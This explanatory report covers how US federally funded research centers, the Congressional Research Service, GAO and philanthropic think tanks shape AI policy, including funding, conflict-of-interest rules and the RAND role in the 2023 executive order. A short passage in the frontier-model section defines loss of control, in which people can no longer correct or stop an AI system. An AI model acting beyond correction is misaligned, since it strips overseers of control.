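# Government-funded research centers and in-government analysts on AI policy

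## What government-funded and in-government researchers are

Governments buy much of the research behind their AI policy from outside organizations and employ analysts to do the rest. In the United States, four kinds of groups do this work: research centers that contractors run for federal agencies, a research service that works for Congress, an office that audits agencies for Congress, and a technology assessment team inside that audit office. Some countries give technology assessment to a separate office instead. All four groups promise unbiased work, but they serve different readers and give different kinds of answers to the same question.

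### Who answers a question about buying AI

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research center that a US agency funds under a long-term contract and a private, nonprofit or university contractor runs. The agency, called the center's sponsor, also approves the center's work and reviews it. An agency deciding whether to buy a particular AI system can turn to an FFRDC before it signs a contract. MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs six FFRDCs, says in *FFRDCs—A Primer* that a center may help plan an acquisition, evaluate bids and advise the board that picks the supplier. Centers can do this work because they neither make nor market what the government is buying. They may also see suppliers' proprietary data, which ordinary contractors usually may not.

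For an AI system, the center may answer with an assurance plan. AI assurance means gathering evidence that a system works acceptably for a given use and keeping its risks within agreed limits. MITRE (2024) divides the process into four steps: finding out what assurance the system needs, describing and ranking the risks, evaluating them, and managing them. Analysts should finish the analysis before deployment, and the plan then stays with the system for officials to consult when they decide how to use it. In its account of a summit with federal officials, MITRE (2024) called the science and engineering of assurance "nascent" and reported gaps even in judging how consequential a given system is, which determines how much assurance it needs.

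A member of Congress with a question about the same product would go to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a policy and legal research staff within the Library of Congress. One such case arose on February 27, 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of Defense (DOD, also called the Department of War since 2025) moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. By Anthropic's account, it had asked DOD to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from the permitted uses. CRS's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), updated in October, explains the orders and the two lawsuits that followed. Anthropic won one in August but lost the other in September, so DOD may still remove the company's products from its own systems.

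The paper then lists options for Congress: examine how far DOD's authority reaches, legislate on sensitive uses of AI, or wait. It closes with questions for members to consider, including how hard and costly it is for an agency to switch AI models. It makes no recommendation for or against using Claude.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, mostly looks at purchases that agencies have already made. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis asked it to review how agencies buy AI, and GAO spent 18 months producing *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The auditors picked 13 purchases at four agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed the officials in charge. They chose the military cases using a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Department of Defense.

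GAO found that Army officials had turned down a proposal for AI targeting software priced at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have totaled more than $500 million a year in license fees. The Department of Veterans Affairs had dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The department did not record the lessons, although it had several other AI purchases under way for the same purpose. GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its officials to collect such lessons, and all four agreed. GAO calls its sample of 13 hand-picked cases "nongeneralizable" because it can show that a mistake happens but not how often.

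A technology assessment is a study for legislators of a technology's likely effects and the policy choices it raises, rather than of a single purchase. GAO describes its assessments as outlining the potential of new products and processes and offering policy options. A policy option is a possible action set out with its advantages and drawbacks, without advice to take it. When GAO makes a recommendation, it advises a named body to take a specific action, and someone can check later whether it did. GAO produces both, depending on the type of study. In May 2026 GAO published a framework for comparing US AI capabilities and capacity with those of other nations, based on a literature search and on surveys, interviews and meetings with experts. The framework is meant to help analysts decide which of many factors matter most to competitiveness and then draft options for improving it.

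### The four kinds of body compared

RAND's *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came from the National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that the nonprofit RAND Corporation runs for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to its research brief, RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Congress asked for the study in the 2019 defense authorization act, and so did the director of DOD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which paid for it. The study was thus an outside assessment of the military's readiness for AI, commissioned by an office that was itself responsible for military AI.

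Congress controls the questions more tightly at the Congressional Research Service (CRS). CRS (2006) stated that only members of Congress and their staffs could place requests and that it made no policy recommendations. The law governing CRS (reproduced on FindLaw) requires it to help committees weigh legislative proposals "without partisan bias".

| Kind of body | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who may publish | Does it recommend action? | AI example |
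|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor-run center (FFRDC) | The sponsor, and sometimes other agencies | The sponsor, at times because a law requires the study | The center, generally once the government has cleared the text | Yes | RAND's study of DOD's readiness for AI |
| Legislature's research service (CRS) | Congress | Members of Congress and their staff | CRS, for its general reports; replies to individual offices are confidential | No; it lists options and questions | The Congressional Research Service paper on federal use of Anthropic's models |
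| Audit office (GAO) | Congress | Committees and members, by request or through a law | GAO, except for classified or sensitive material | Yes, to named agencies | GAO's review of 13 AI purchases |
| Technology assessment office (in the US, a team in GAO) | Congress | Mainly committees and members | GAO | No; it offers policy options | GAO's framework for judging AI competitiveness |

Publishing practices vary more than the column on publishing shows. A paper by Jin and Kapusta (2025), a DOD civilian and a MITRE researcher, proposes a way for DOD to field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. According to a notice in the paper, DOD's prepublication review office cleared it on March 11, 2025. A center's advice on an ongoing purchase may never become public. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) still describes its analysis as confidential, but it also directs readers to a public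 website for its reports. Its catalogue of AI work, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has twelve subject headings and includes a paper on removing Chinese AI models from federal agencies.

"Independent" also means something different for each kind of organization. An FFRDC must be independent of the companies whose products it judges, but it gets most of its money from its sponsor. CRS is independent of both parties but is part of Congress. GAO is independent of the agencies it audits, but it also works for Congress.

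### How large the federally funded centers are

The contractor-run centers are by far the largest group, and most of them have little to do with policy. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counted 41 centers sponsored by 12 agencies as of February 2026. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 and DOD 10. In fiscal year 2024, the centers carried out more than $31 billion of research and development, or 17% of all that the federal government funded, up from 5% in 1953. These totals cover every subject from astronomy to cancer, and Gallo gives no separate figure for AI.

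DOD sorts the centers into three categories, and the National Science Foundation, which keeps the official list, uses the same ones:

- **Research and development laboratories** (26 centers) invent and prototype new technology and pass it on to industry. All 16 Energy Department centers are in this category, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore.
- **Study and analysis centers** (10 centers) give agencies analysis and advice on policy and strategy. RAND runs four of them. The Institute for Defense Analyses, another nonprofit, runs two, one of which serves DOD and the other the National Science Foundation.
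- **System engineering and integration centers** (5 centers) help agencies specify, choose and test complex systems. MITRE runs four, and the Aerospace Corporation runs the fifth.

Gallo's center-by-center figures add up to about $27 billion for the laboratories, $3.3 billion for the engineering centers and $885 million for the study centers. The study centers, which specialize in policy analysis, therefore get less than 3% of the total, and even that includes work on health care, biodefense and nuclear waste. MITRE's six centers spent about $2.4 billion in total, and RAND's four spent about $235 million.

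The categories are only a rough guide to what a center does. MITRE's aviation center counts as a laboratory and its health care center as a study center. Centers in all three categories work on AI.

### Bodies that are easy to confuse with them

"Laboratory" is the most confusing term because it covers two kinds of institution. Los Alamos is an FFRDC, and its scientists work for a contractor. Scientists at an in-house agency laboratory are federal employees, and the agency manages them directly.

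The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a bureau of the Department of Commerce, is a government agency too. It writes technical standards and guidance, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests commercial AI systems and develops testing methods for others to use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's research bears on AI policy, but the agency is part of the executive branch, and the president can assign it tasks by order. NIST also sponsors its own FFRDC, a cybersecurity center that MITRE runs.

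University affiliated research centers are the organizations in this section most similar to FFRDCs. All 15 have DOD sponsors and, like FFRDCs, a long-term relationship with the agency that funds them. Gallo says they differ mainly in that they must belong to a university, must include education in their mission, and have more freedom to compete for other contracts. In fiscal year 2023, federal agencies committed $355,000 to one center and $963 million to another.

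The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private nonprofit institution chartered by Congress. Agencies often pay for their studies, but a new committee of outside experts writes each one. Ordinary consultancies are even further removed from government. They compete for government work, which a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) may not do, and they can have clients in the industry they advise on.

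Philanthropic think tanks, which are policy research organizations funded mainly by foundations and private donors, choose more of their own questions and can publish without an agency's approval, but they usually lack inside access. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has studied federal AI spending by searching public contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Its 2026 data contain 1,743 contracts, covering far more of the market than GAO's 13 cases. But such a search can easily miss AI included in other products. GAO found, for example, that the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, acquired maintenance-tracking software to which the vendor had added a chatbot that nobody had specified.

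The same organization can appear under more than one of these headings, because the FFRDC label applies to a center and not to the organization that runs it. The ban on competing with private firms, for instance, does not apply to the parent organization. When the White House budget office asked how agencies should buy AI, MITRE (2024) replied in its own name, through its Center for Data-Driven Policy, which is not one of its six FFRDCs. RAND also publishes advice on buying AI. Its *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) concluded that AI that generates text and images could greatly improve the planning and assessment of influence activities (efforts to shape what foreign audiences think and do), but that DOD lacked the investment and coordinated effort needed to use it. To judge how independent a RAND or MITRE publication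 is, a reader has to find out which part of the organization produced it and who paid for it.

### Frontier models and loss of control

Much of these bodies' AI work concerns everyday software such as chatbots, image analysis and claims processing. Questions about the gravest risks mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can stop being a frontier model when more capable ones are developed.

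Law and policy need a more precise definition, which is hard to write. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks companies to let the government examine "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before wider release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order does not define the term. The order leaves the definition to a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous in some other way could fall outside the category.

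Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A national security memorandum of June 5, 2026 touches on this concern in calling for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Evidence that a frontier model is controllable is difficult to supply in the form these institutions are used to, because an assurance plan gathers evidence about a given use, such as spotting damaged houses in aerial photographs, and a frontier model has no single use to test against.

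## How the rules for federally funded centers protect and limit their independence

All 41 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) work under one rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. The older version, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, dates from 1990. When the government overhauled the regulation in 2025, it simplified the rule's wording and renumbered it as 35.401 to 35.409. *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* shows the two versions side by side, and the main duties are nearly the same in both. Most of these duties keep a center at a distance from industry, but few distance it from the agency that funds it.

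### What each clause is for

An agency may set up a center only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. Without that condition, any office could call a favorite contractor a federally funded center and skip competitive bidding. Under the 2025 text, the agency must also publish its plan at least 90 days ahead, invite comments, notify the White House science office, and make sure the government has enough expertise to judge the center's work.

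The center has special access to suppliers' proprietary data and to the government's own data, employees, buildings and equipment. An adviser comparing two suppliers' AI systems needs to see how each one works. Suppliers will not willingly show that to a firm that might later bid against them, so the rule forbids a center to use its access to compete with private companies. The new text says a center "must not" do this, replacing the softer phrase "not the Government's intent". A separate rule bans centers from bidding against companies for federal work, except for a contract to run an FFRDC.

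The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), an instruction to DOD's own offices, is stricter. DOD's centers may do no commercial work, and they may work for other agencies only if DOD approves first. This reassures suppliers, but it leaves a center with almost no other source of income. When agencies cancel work, as they did at MITRE in 2025, the center cannot seek commercial clients. The parent organization has more freedom (RAND, for example, also takes philanthropic money), but DOD does not normally let parents other than universities work for profit-making companies.

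A center must also be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. For example, a center would have a conflict if it advised the Army on targeting software while its parent held a stake in one of the vendors. The center must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor so that the agency can identify and address conflicts. DOD's version of this duty covers a center's "activities and interactions", which, read literally, would include its conversations with DOD's critics.

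The duty that bears most directly on independence is to operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence", but the rule defines neither objectivity nor independence and sets out no procedure for disputes over unwelcome findings. DOD's instruction makes the sponsor responsible for assessing the center's objectivity in its periodic review, so the agency that receives the advice also judges whether that advice was independent.

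No agreement may run longer than five years without that review, which is meant to stop a center from outliving its purpose. Many contractors still stay for decades. Gallo notes that RAND has run Project Air Force, its center for the Air Force, since 1946. Long ties help a center recruit experts, and its contractor is exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring. A researcher at such a long-running center can probably deliver bad news more easily than a consultant on a six-month contract, but she delivers it to the agency that will decide on the next renewal.

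### Conflicts of interest in practice

The acquisition rule mentions only organizational conflicts of interest, but DOD also covers personal ones. Officers, trustees, consultants and others who can influence findings must declare their financial interests each year, including holdings of more than $15,000 in a single company, unless the parent organization checks for conflicts on each task instead. DOD's supplement to the regulation, *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, bars DOD from funding a center if one of its trustees sits on the board of a profit-making DOD contractor, unless DOD has approved a conflict policy for the center's board.

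GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) examined the five centers that do studies and analysis for DOD: three at RAND, one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the Center for Naval Analyses. All five had conflict-of-interest policies in line with the regulation and the instruction. RAND screens its staff for each task because they do not know at the start of a year which projects they will join. Staff at the Center for Naval Analyses who skip their ethics training cannot open their time cards, and so go unpaid. One RAND employee who inherited stock during a project sold it. The auditors read the policies but learned how they worked in practice mostly from the centers' representatives, so the finding is better evidence that the safeguards exist than that they catch every conflict.

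DOD officials also told GAO that a sponsor's "degree of control" over a center's business affairs can limit the risk of organizational conflicts. In effect, DOD keeps its centers separate from industry by keeping them dependent on DOD. The screening for conflicts covers shares, outside jobs and relatives in the industry, but not the wish to please a sponsor.

### One study, from question to release

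Suppose an Army office wants to know whether software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is reliable enough to field. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the office is the "work sponsor". It must justify using an FFRDC instead of another source, then write a project description with a research design, a method, a schedule and a list of products. The center's staff may help draft it. The office may consult several centers but cannot share one center's ideas with another without written consent.

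The office probably has its greatest influence at this point. If it asks whether the software beats the current tool, and not whether the Army should automate the task at all, the center will answer the narrower question without anyone having to suppress a finding. GAO found that DOD requested about 93% of the roughly 600 projects a year that the five study centers began for it between 2013 and 2017. The projects were worth from $2,000 to $11 million each. Centers may also do some independent research, with the sponsor's knowledge but without its "explicit direction".

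Next, the senior official who oversees the center, called the primary sponsor, must approve the project before it goes on contract. The official checks it against the sponsoring agreement, which sets a center's purpose, the work it may do and the terms of its review. The 2019 agreement with the Institute for Defense Analyses lists four areas of competence: evaluations of systems and capabilities, technology assessments, assessments of forces and strategy, and analyses of resources and support. Most military questions about AI would fit at least one.

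Priority is likely to be the harder test, since sponsors want more work than the centers can do. According to a U.S. Air Force budget document for fiscal year 2018, a steering group under the Vice Chief of Staff approves Project Air Force's research each year. The project's sponsoring agreement requires a general, or a civilian of equal rank, to sponsor each study and stay involved in it. It will therefore be hard to get a question approved for study if no one of that rank wants it answered.

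The center then needs data. The work sponsor helps to obtain it, but even a center with a right of access may wait a long time. In 2017 DOD began a pilot, ordered by Congress, to spare centers from seeking permission from "hundreds of contractors" for the information a project needed, the trade news site MeriTalk reported from a GAO review. Six of DOD's ten centers enrolled 33 projects, and GAO expected the pilot to end in December 2020. Where centers must still seek those permissions, a sponsor can narrow a study by being slow to help.

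During a project, the Army office has a monitor follow its progress and report any concerns. The office usually rates the result afterward. The Air Force has had its offices score the value of RAND's projects from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("very good"), and such scores are considered in the review that precedes renewal. The instruction gives the monitor no authority to rewrite a finding, but a center whose renewal depends partly on its scores has a reason to care how those offices receive its findings.

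Finally, the center must file its results with the Defense Technical Information Center, DOD's archive of research reports, unless they are top secret or fall into a few other classified categories. Filing a report there does not make it public. For public release, the DOD instruction requires only that each sponsoring agreement describe a process for "pre-publication review". It sets no deadline for that review, lists no acceptable reasons for refusal and provides no appeal, so the terms can differ from center to center.

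Centers do not publish all of their work. RAND, for example, runs a portal, open only to Department of the Air Force personnel, with draft reports and informal papers that the government has not cleared for public release or that RAND has not put on its main website. Much of this material may be withheld for good reason, because it is unfinished or sensitive. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of it was withheld because it embarrassed someone, so they should treat a center's published reports as a selection from its work.

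It is even harder to trace what the agency does with the advice. In 2019 neither DOD nor the primary sponsors tracked whether anyone had carried out the study centers' recommendations, although RAND had begun doing so for its Air Force work. Some studies clearly had effects. The Air Force credited a 2010 RAND study of aircraft repair shops with helping to save up to $300 million a year. But such success stories come from people with a stake in them. An Air Force official told GAO that RAND itself had collected the 28 examples, out of 207 projects, that the Air Force used in its 2015 review of the center.

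### The staff-year cap and the ban on new defense centers

Congress limits how much work DOD may buy from its centers each year, measured in staff years of technical effort, each equal to 1,810 paid hours of professional work. The cap dates from the 1990s, when critics thought DOD was using the centers inefficiently. From 2013 to 2017, Congress allowed 5,750 staff years annually, with no more than 1,125 of them for the five study centers. By fiscal year 2021, according to GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022), the limits were 6,053 and 1,148. DOD's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* web page gives the same numbers as the current ceiling.

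The study centers' allowance grew by 23 staff years, or about 2%, between 2013 and 2021. In fiscal year 2018, DOD committed about $380 million to them under the cap. If they used their full allowance, a staff year cost roughly $340,000, including overhead.

DOD officials have told GAO that demand is well above the cap and that work that does not fit has to wait for a later year. A year's delay could make a study of AI much less useful. The argument for the cap is that it makes DOD choose its most important questions. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises DOD, had doubts. As Gallo recounts, it wrote in 2016 that it was "not clear how much rigor" went into dividing up the staff years. The cap does not count work for other agencies, and Congress limits intelligence work separately.

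In every annual defense appropriations act since 1993, Congress has also barred DOD from establishing any new FFRDC. The youngest of DOD's ten centers date from 1984. DOD therefore cannot create an FFRDC for AI and has to send its AI questions to centers it created for other purposes, where AI work competes with all other work for the same staff years.

### Work without competition

Companies that sell analysis and engineering to the government have long complained that the centers get work without competing for it. The Professional Services Council, their trade association, argued in 2012 that private firms were at least as good as the centers at systems engineering. It added that a 2009 law on weapons purchases had encouraged the growth of firms with no conflicts of interest. The Defense Business Board partly agreed in 2016. It thought companies could now supply most of the technical services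 that once only an FFRDC could provide, but that the centers were often still the better choice for work that involved possible conflicts of interest or rivals' confidential information, or that required long experience with an agency.

DOD says it looks for alternatives before it renews a center's contract. GAO confirmed in 2022 that every primary sponsor had done so, though in very different ways. An outside firm narrowed 1,645 possible replacements for the Center for Naval Analyses to 21. Each had the skills for part of the work, but the sponsor concluded that only the existing center had every skill in one organization. The sponsor of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University asked 91 of the institute's clients whether they had looked elsewhere.

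These exercises are decent evidence that no single rival could take over a whole center. They are weaker evidence that each study has to go to the center, because a firm that could do one study well would still fail a test that requires doing them all. Some of the justifications also cite advantages that only the incumbent can have, such as the expertise that one sponsor said its center had built up over almost 70 years with DOD.

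Opening the contracts to competition also has drawbacks. The Department of Energy moved toward open competition for its laboratories under pressure from Congress. In 2009 it estimated that one competition took about 18 months of department staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. By its own account, the new contractors had mostly done no better than the old ones. In 2018 it replaced the contractor at Los Alamos after health and safety problems, but the winning partnership included the University of California, which had been part of the previous management.

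A related complaint is mission creep, in which a center takes on subjects or customers outside its original purpose. Critics say this takes work from companies and distracts the center from the need that justified it. Agencies respond with approval rules. The Energy Department's Office of Science, for example, requires an in-depth review when a laboratory's outside work exceeds 20% of its operating budget. Such rules are hard to apply to AI, which is new to most centers' missions but comes up in nearly everything they already study.

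### Too little oversight, or too much

GAO's main criticism in 2022 was that DOD could not easily tell how well its centers were doing. Each primary sponsor assesses its own center every year, but the office in charge of the whole program has no guaranteed right to see the results and can count on full information only at the five-year review. Between reviews it depends on the sponsors' goodwill, and some had resisted its requests for other information, such as spending on individual projects. Sponsors of six of the ten centers also told GAO that they struggled to measure effectiveness, since a study's results may take years to appear or be hard to quantify.

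GAO recommended that DOD require sponsors to share performance information annually, and DOD agreed. Three years later, GAO reported that the recommendation was still open and that, as of June 2025, DOD was reviewing the revised instruction. In May 2026, Gallo still listed the change as one Congress could order.

The Department of Homeland Security, which sponsors three centers, had similar problems. GAO found in 2024 that the department's check for overlapping research might miss some of the centers' projects. The office managing the department's FFRDC program was also relying on incomplete survey responses and had not fully analyzed users' written comments. At both departments, a sponsor's statement that its center performs well is based largely on feedback from the center's customers, who may mark down a study because it was late, wrong or unwelcome.

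Critics of the Energy Department have made the opposite complaint. In a 2013 joint report that Gallo quotes, three think tanks with very different politics (the Heritage Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) argued that the department was micromanaging its laboratories. They wrote that hundreds of officials in site offices approved and rechecked decisions that belonged to research teams. They wanted the department to give the laboratories more freedom and to punish a failing contractor, by dismissal if necessary, without imposing new rules on all the others.

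## Contract funding and philanthropic funding compared

A sponsor can decide what a center studies without interfering in how its researchers do the work. Independence can therefore be divided into five freedoms: to choose the question, to reach an answer the funder dislikes, to publish it, to see the evidence, and to keep operating after displeasing the funder. Researchers can have some of these without the others. An analyst at a federally funded center may see every test result for the Army's targeting software but be unable to tell anyone outside DOD what she learned, while a think tank scholar can publish anything about the same software but may have little evidence beyond the manufacturer's marketing material.

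| Freedom | Contract-run center (FFRDC) | Philanthropic think tank |
|---|---|---|
| To choose the question | Narrow: the sponsor requests or approves nearly every project | Wide, within the subjects that donors pay for |
| To reach an unwelcome answer | Well protected from vendors, less so from the sponsor | Well protected from agencies, less so from donors |
| To publish it | Usually requires government clearance | Requires no agency's clearance |
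| To see the evidence | Strong, including secret and proprietary data | Weak: public records, interviews and whatever insiders share |
| To survive the funder's displeasure | Contracts of up to five years, but one main customer | No guaranteed term, but possibly several donors |

Access to the evidence probably matters most to an agency about to buy an AI system, but a citizen who wants to know whether the agency should have bought it needs an analyst who can publish the findings.

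### Does a contract make advice candid?

MITRE gives the usual argument for contract funding in its primer on the centers. The argument is that a center can give its sponsor candid advice because it sells no products, does not compete with companies for government work, keeps its contract for years and sees data that outsiders cannot.

The point about products is the strongest. A center that makes no targeting software has none of its own to recommend, and most centers belong to nonprofits, which have no shareholders. RAND, which runs four centers, received only $2.9 million of its $469.7 million in revenue from private companies in fiscal year 2025, according to its *How We're Funded*. But a center does sell its staff's time. Engineers who have advised on a weapons program for ten years will have work for as long as the program lasts, which gives them some reason to conclude that the Army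 should fix it rather than cancel it.

MITRE calls the ban on competition "a supremely defining FFRDC value". The ban keeps a center from using one study to promote itself for the next contract. Centers still face some competition, because DOD's centers share a capped number of staff years and an agency unhappy with a contractor can invite bids from others to run the center. The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969, and some later gave up FFRDC status to compete with industry.

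Contracts can also last for decades. Gallo noted in 2021 that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had operated under the same contract since 1964. But a long contract protects a center less than tenure protects a professor, whom a university cannot ordinarily dismiss for an unpopular paper. The head of the sponsoring agency may decline to renew a center after any five-year review, and an agency can cut a center's work between reviews, as several did in 2025.

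Dependence on one customer was part of the original design. Gallo writes that the government's 1967 criteria required each center to get at least 70% of its funding from a single agency and to do its research under federal direction. A center that is blunt with its main client therefore risks losing much more than a consultancy with twenty clients would.

Centers have far better access to evidence than any think tank. But the sponsor controls much of that access, and the more a study depends on secret or proprietary material, the less of it the center can publish. Center researchers who help write a policy also know it better than any outsider, but they are badly placed to judge it afterward. In 2011 the White House's procurement office confirmed that centers could do work closely tied to the government's own functions, and MITRE lists drafting policy documents among the examples.

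The four claims are mostly true, and they show that a center has little reason to favor a vendor, but not that it will tell its sponsor bad news. There is a decent argument that it will, because an agency that hears only praise is still left with a system that does not work, and a private warning embarrasses nobody. RAND's study of DOD's readiness for AI offers a partial test. RAND publicly criticized DOD for giving its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center too little authority and too few resources. But that center had paid for the study, and the finding was an argument for strengthening it. A harder test would be a published study that recommended closing the office that paid for it.

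Candid advice given in private also doesn't inform people outside the agency that receives it. If a center warns the Army that its software mistakes trucks for tanks in fog, the Army can fix the software or ignore the warning, and Congress and the public may never learn of the warning.

### Does a gift make research independent?

The argument for philanthropic funding is that it lets a think tank take up a subject before any agency has asked about it, publish without clearance, and criticize agencies without depending on them for money. RAND says it relies on philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients.

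Philanthropy built Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) into a large AI policy institute before chatbots made the subject popular. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. For comparison, DOD committed about $380 million in fiscal year 2018 to its five study centers, for every subject they cover.

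Researchers' freedom to choose a topic is limited because donors choose subjects too. Open Philanthropy labels its grants in this field "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". A scholar who thinks the danger from advanced AI is exaggerated is less likely to apply to such a program, and perhaps less likely to get the money, even if the donor never asks for a particular conclusion. A Washington Examiner article critical of these ties acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. That weakens the charge that donors dictate what researchers write, but the field as a whole may still lean one way because people with other views did not get funded. This bias is harder to detect, since every researcher may be honest and checking a single paper would not reveal it.

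How much it matters depends on how many donors there are and how alike they think. The technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that there are few. According to Fortune (2025), she traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives great weight to preventing catastrophes. Her list includes Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange, and she names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. Open Philanthropy rejected the idea that it spreads doom, and a spokesperson said that science and technology had "drastically improved human well-being". This reply addresses the charge of pessimism better than the concern that a few donors provide much of the money.

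A list of donors can also look more varied than it is. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense think tank, listed Open Philanthropy in its top bracket of supporters for 2022–23, at $500,000 or more, and Georgetown's CSET in the next bracket down. Open Philanthropy had been funding nearly all of CSET, so the money behind the two entries may have come largely from the same source. The top bracket also includes the arms maker Northrop Grumman and an Air Force office, so a think tank that takes donors' money may not be independent of agencies or vendors either.

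Funders and researchers in this field know each other well. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says that many of the grantmaker's staff are active in, or have close personal ties to, communities that benefit from its grants. The grantmaker considers these ties useful for context but also a source of conflicts it has to manage. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the subjects it works on overlap "a bunch" with those of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company that makes ChatGPT.

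The donors' investments raise a more ordinary conflict of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 he moved his stake, by then worth around $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit personally from those shares, but as long as the charity holds them, how much it can give still rises and falls with the value of a company whose products its grantees study.

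A think tank with more donors can more easily survive losing one, and the field is gaining donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the organization directed more than $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, over twice as much as the year before. But The Next Web expects the next wave of money to come from shares in the two leading AI labs, and warns that a fall in those shares would shrink the budget for scrutinizing the labs just when scrutiny was most needed. That is a trade publication's prediction, but the risk is plausible, because donors who hold the same stock could all have less to give at the same time.

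Think tanks have no contractual right to see the government's evidence, so they sometimes get closer to it by lending staff to agencies. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior posts in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022. While there, he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan worked on the limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He told the Washington Examiner that he had obeyed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents the newspaper obtained do not contradict him. They show who hired and paid him, but not that a donor shaped the export limits.

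Most evidence on both sides of this debate is limited to payments, job histories and shared opinions. Better evidence would compare the conclusions of researchers who study the same question with different funders, and count the studies that nobody funded.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND takes both contract and philanthropic funding, so it is the hardest organization to classify. Besides the National Defense Research Institute, it runs federally funded centers for the Air Force, the Army and the Department of Homeland Security. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the division that runs the institute also works for philanthropic foundations, but outside the federally funded center.

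Matheny became RAND's president after leaving the White House, and Open Philanthropy soon began to support him there. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny used to start a training program in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes a gift of $10.5 million that October. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million for the training program and the research fund, and another $6 million that Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* describes a gift of $2.5 million in May 2025, part of it for a center on China. The five gifts total $27 million.

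The donor, Open Philanthropy, left all five to be spent at Matheny's discretion. On paper, that gives him much more freedom to choose the question than a military sponsor allows. Open Philanthropy's stated reason was that his earlier work at CSET, in the White House and at an intelligence research agency had impressed it, and a donor that picks a leader for his record has less need to set conditions.

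On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. Its fourth section required companies building the most powerful models to give the government records of their training and the results of safety tests. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts, especially for that section. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to demand an explanation.

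Cruz argued that RAND had an "outsized role" in an order that would hold back new AI companies and protect established ones. He pointed to $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and to an Anthropic announcement from a year earlier that named Matheny as one of five members of a trust overseeing the company. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* also mentions accusations from inside RAND that it was pushing an effective altruist agenda.

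By Cruz's own account, Matheny acknowledged before the signing that RAND had helped with the draft. A RAND spokesperson later described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz thought was an attempt to play down the work. The two descriptions are compatible, since initial recommendations can run to many pages and the White House can still rewrite them.

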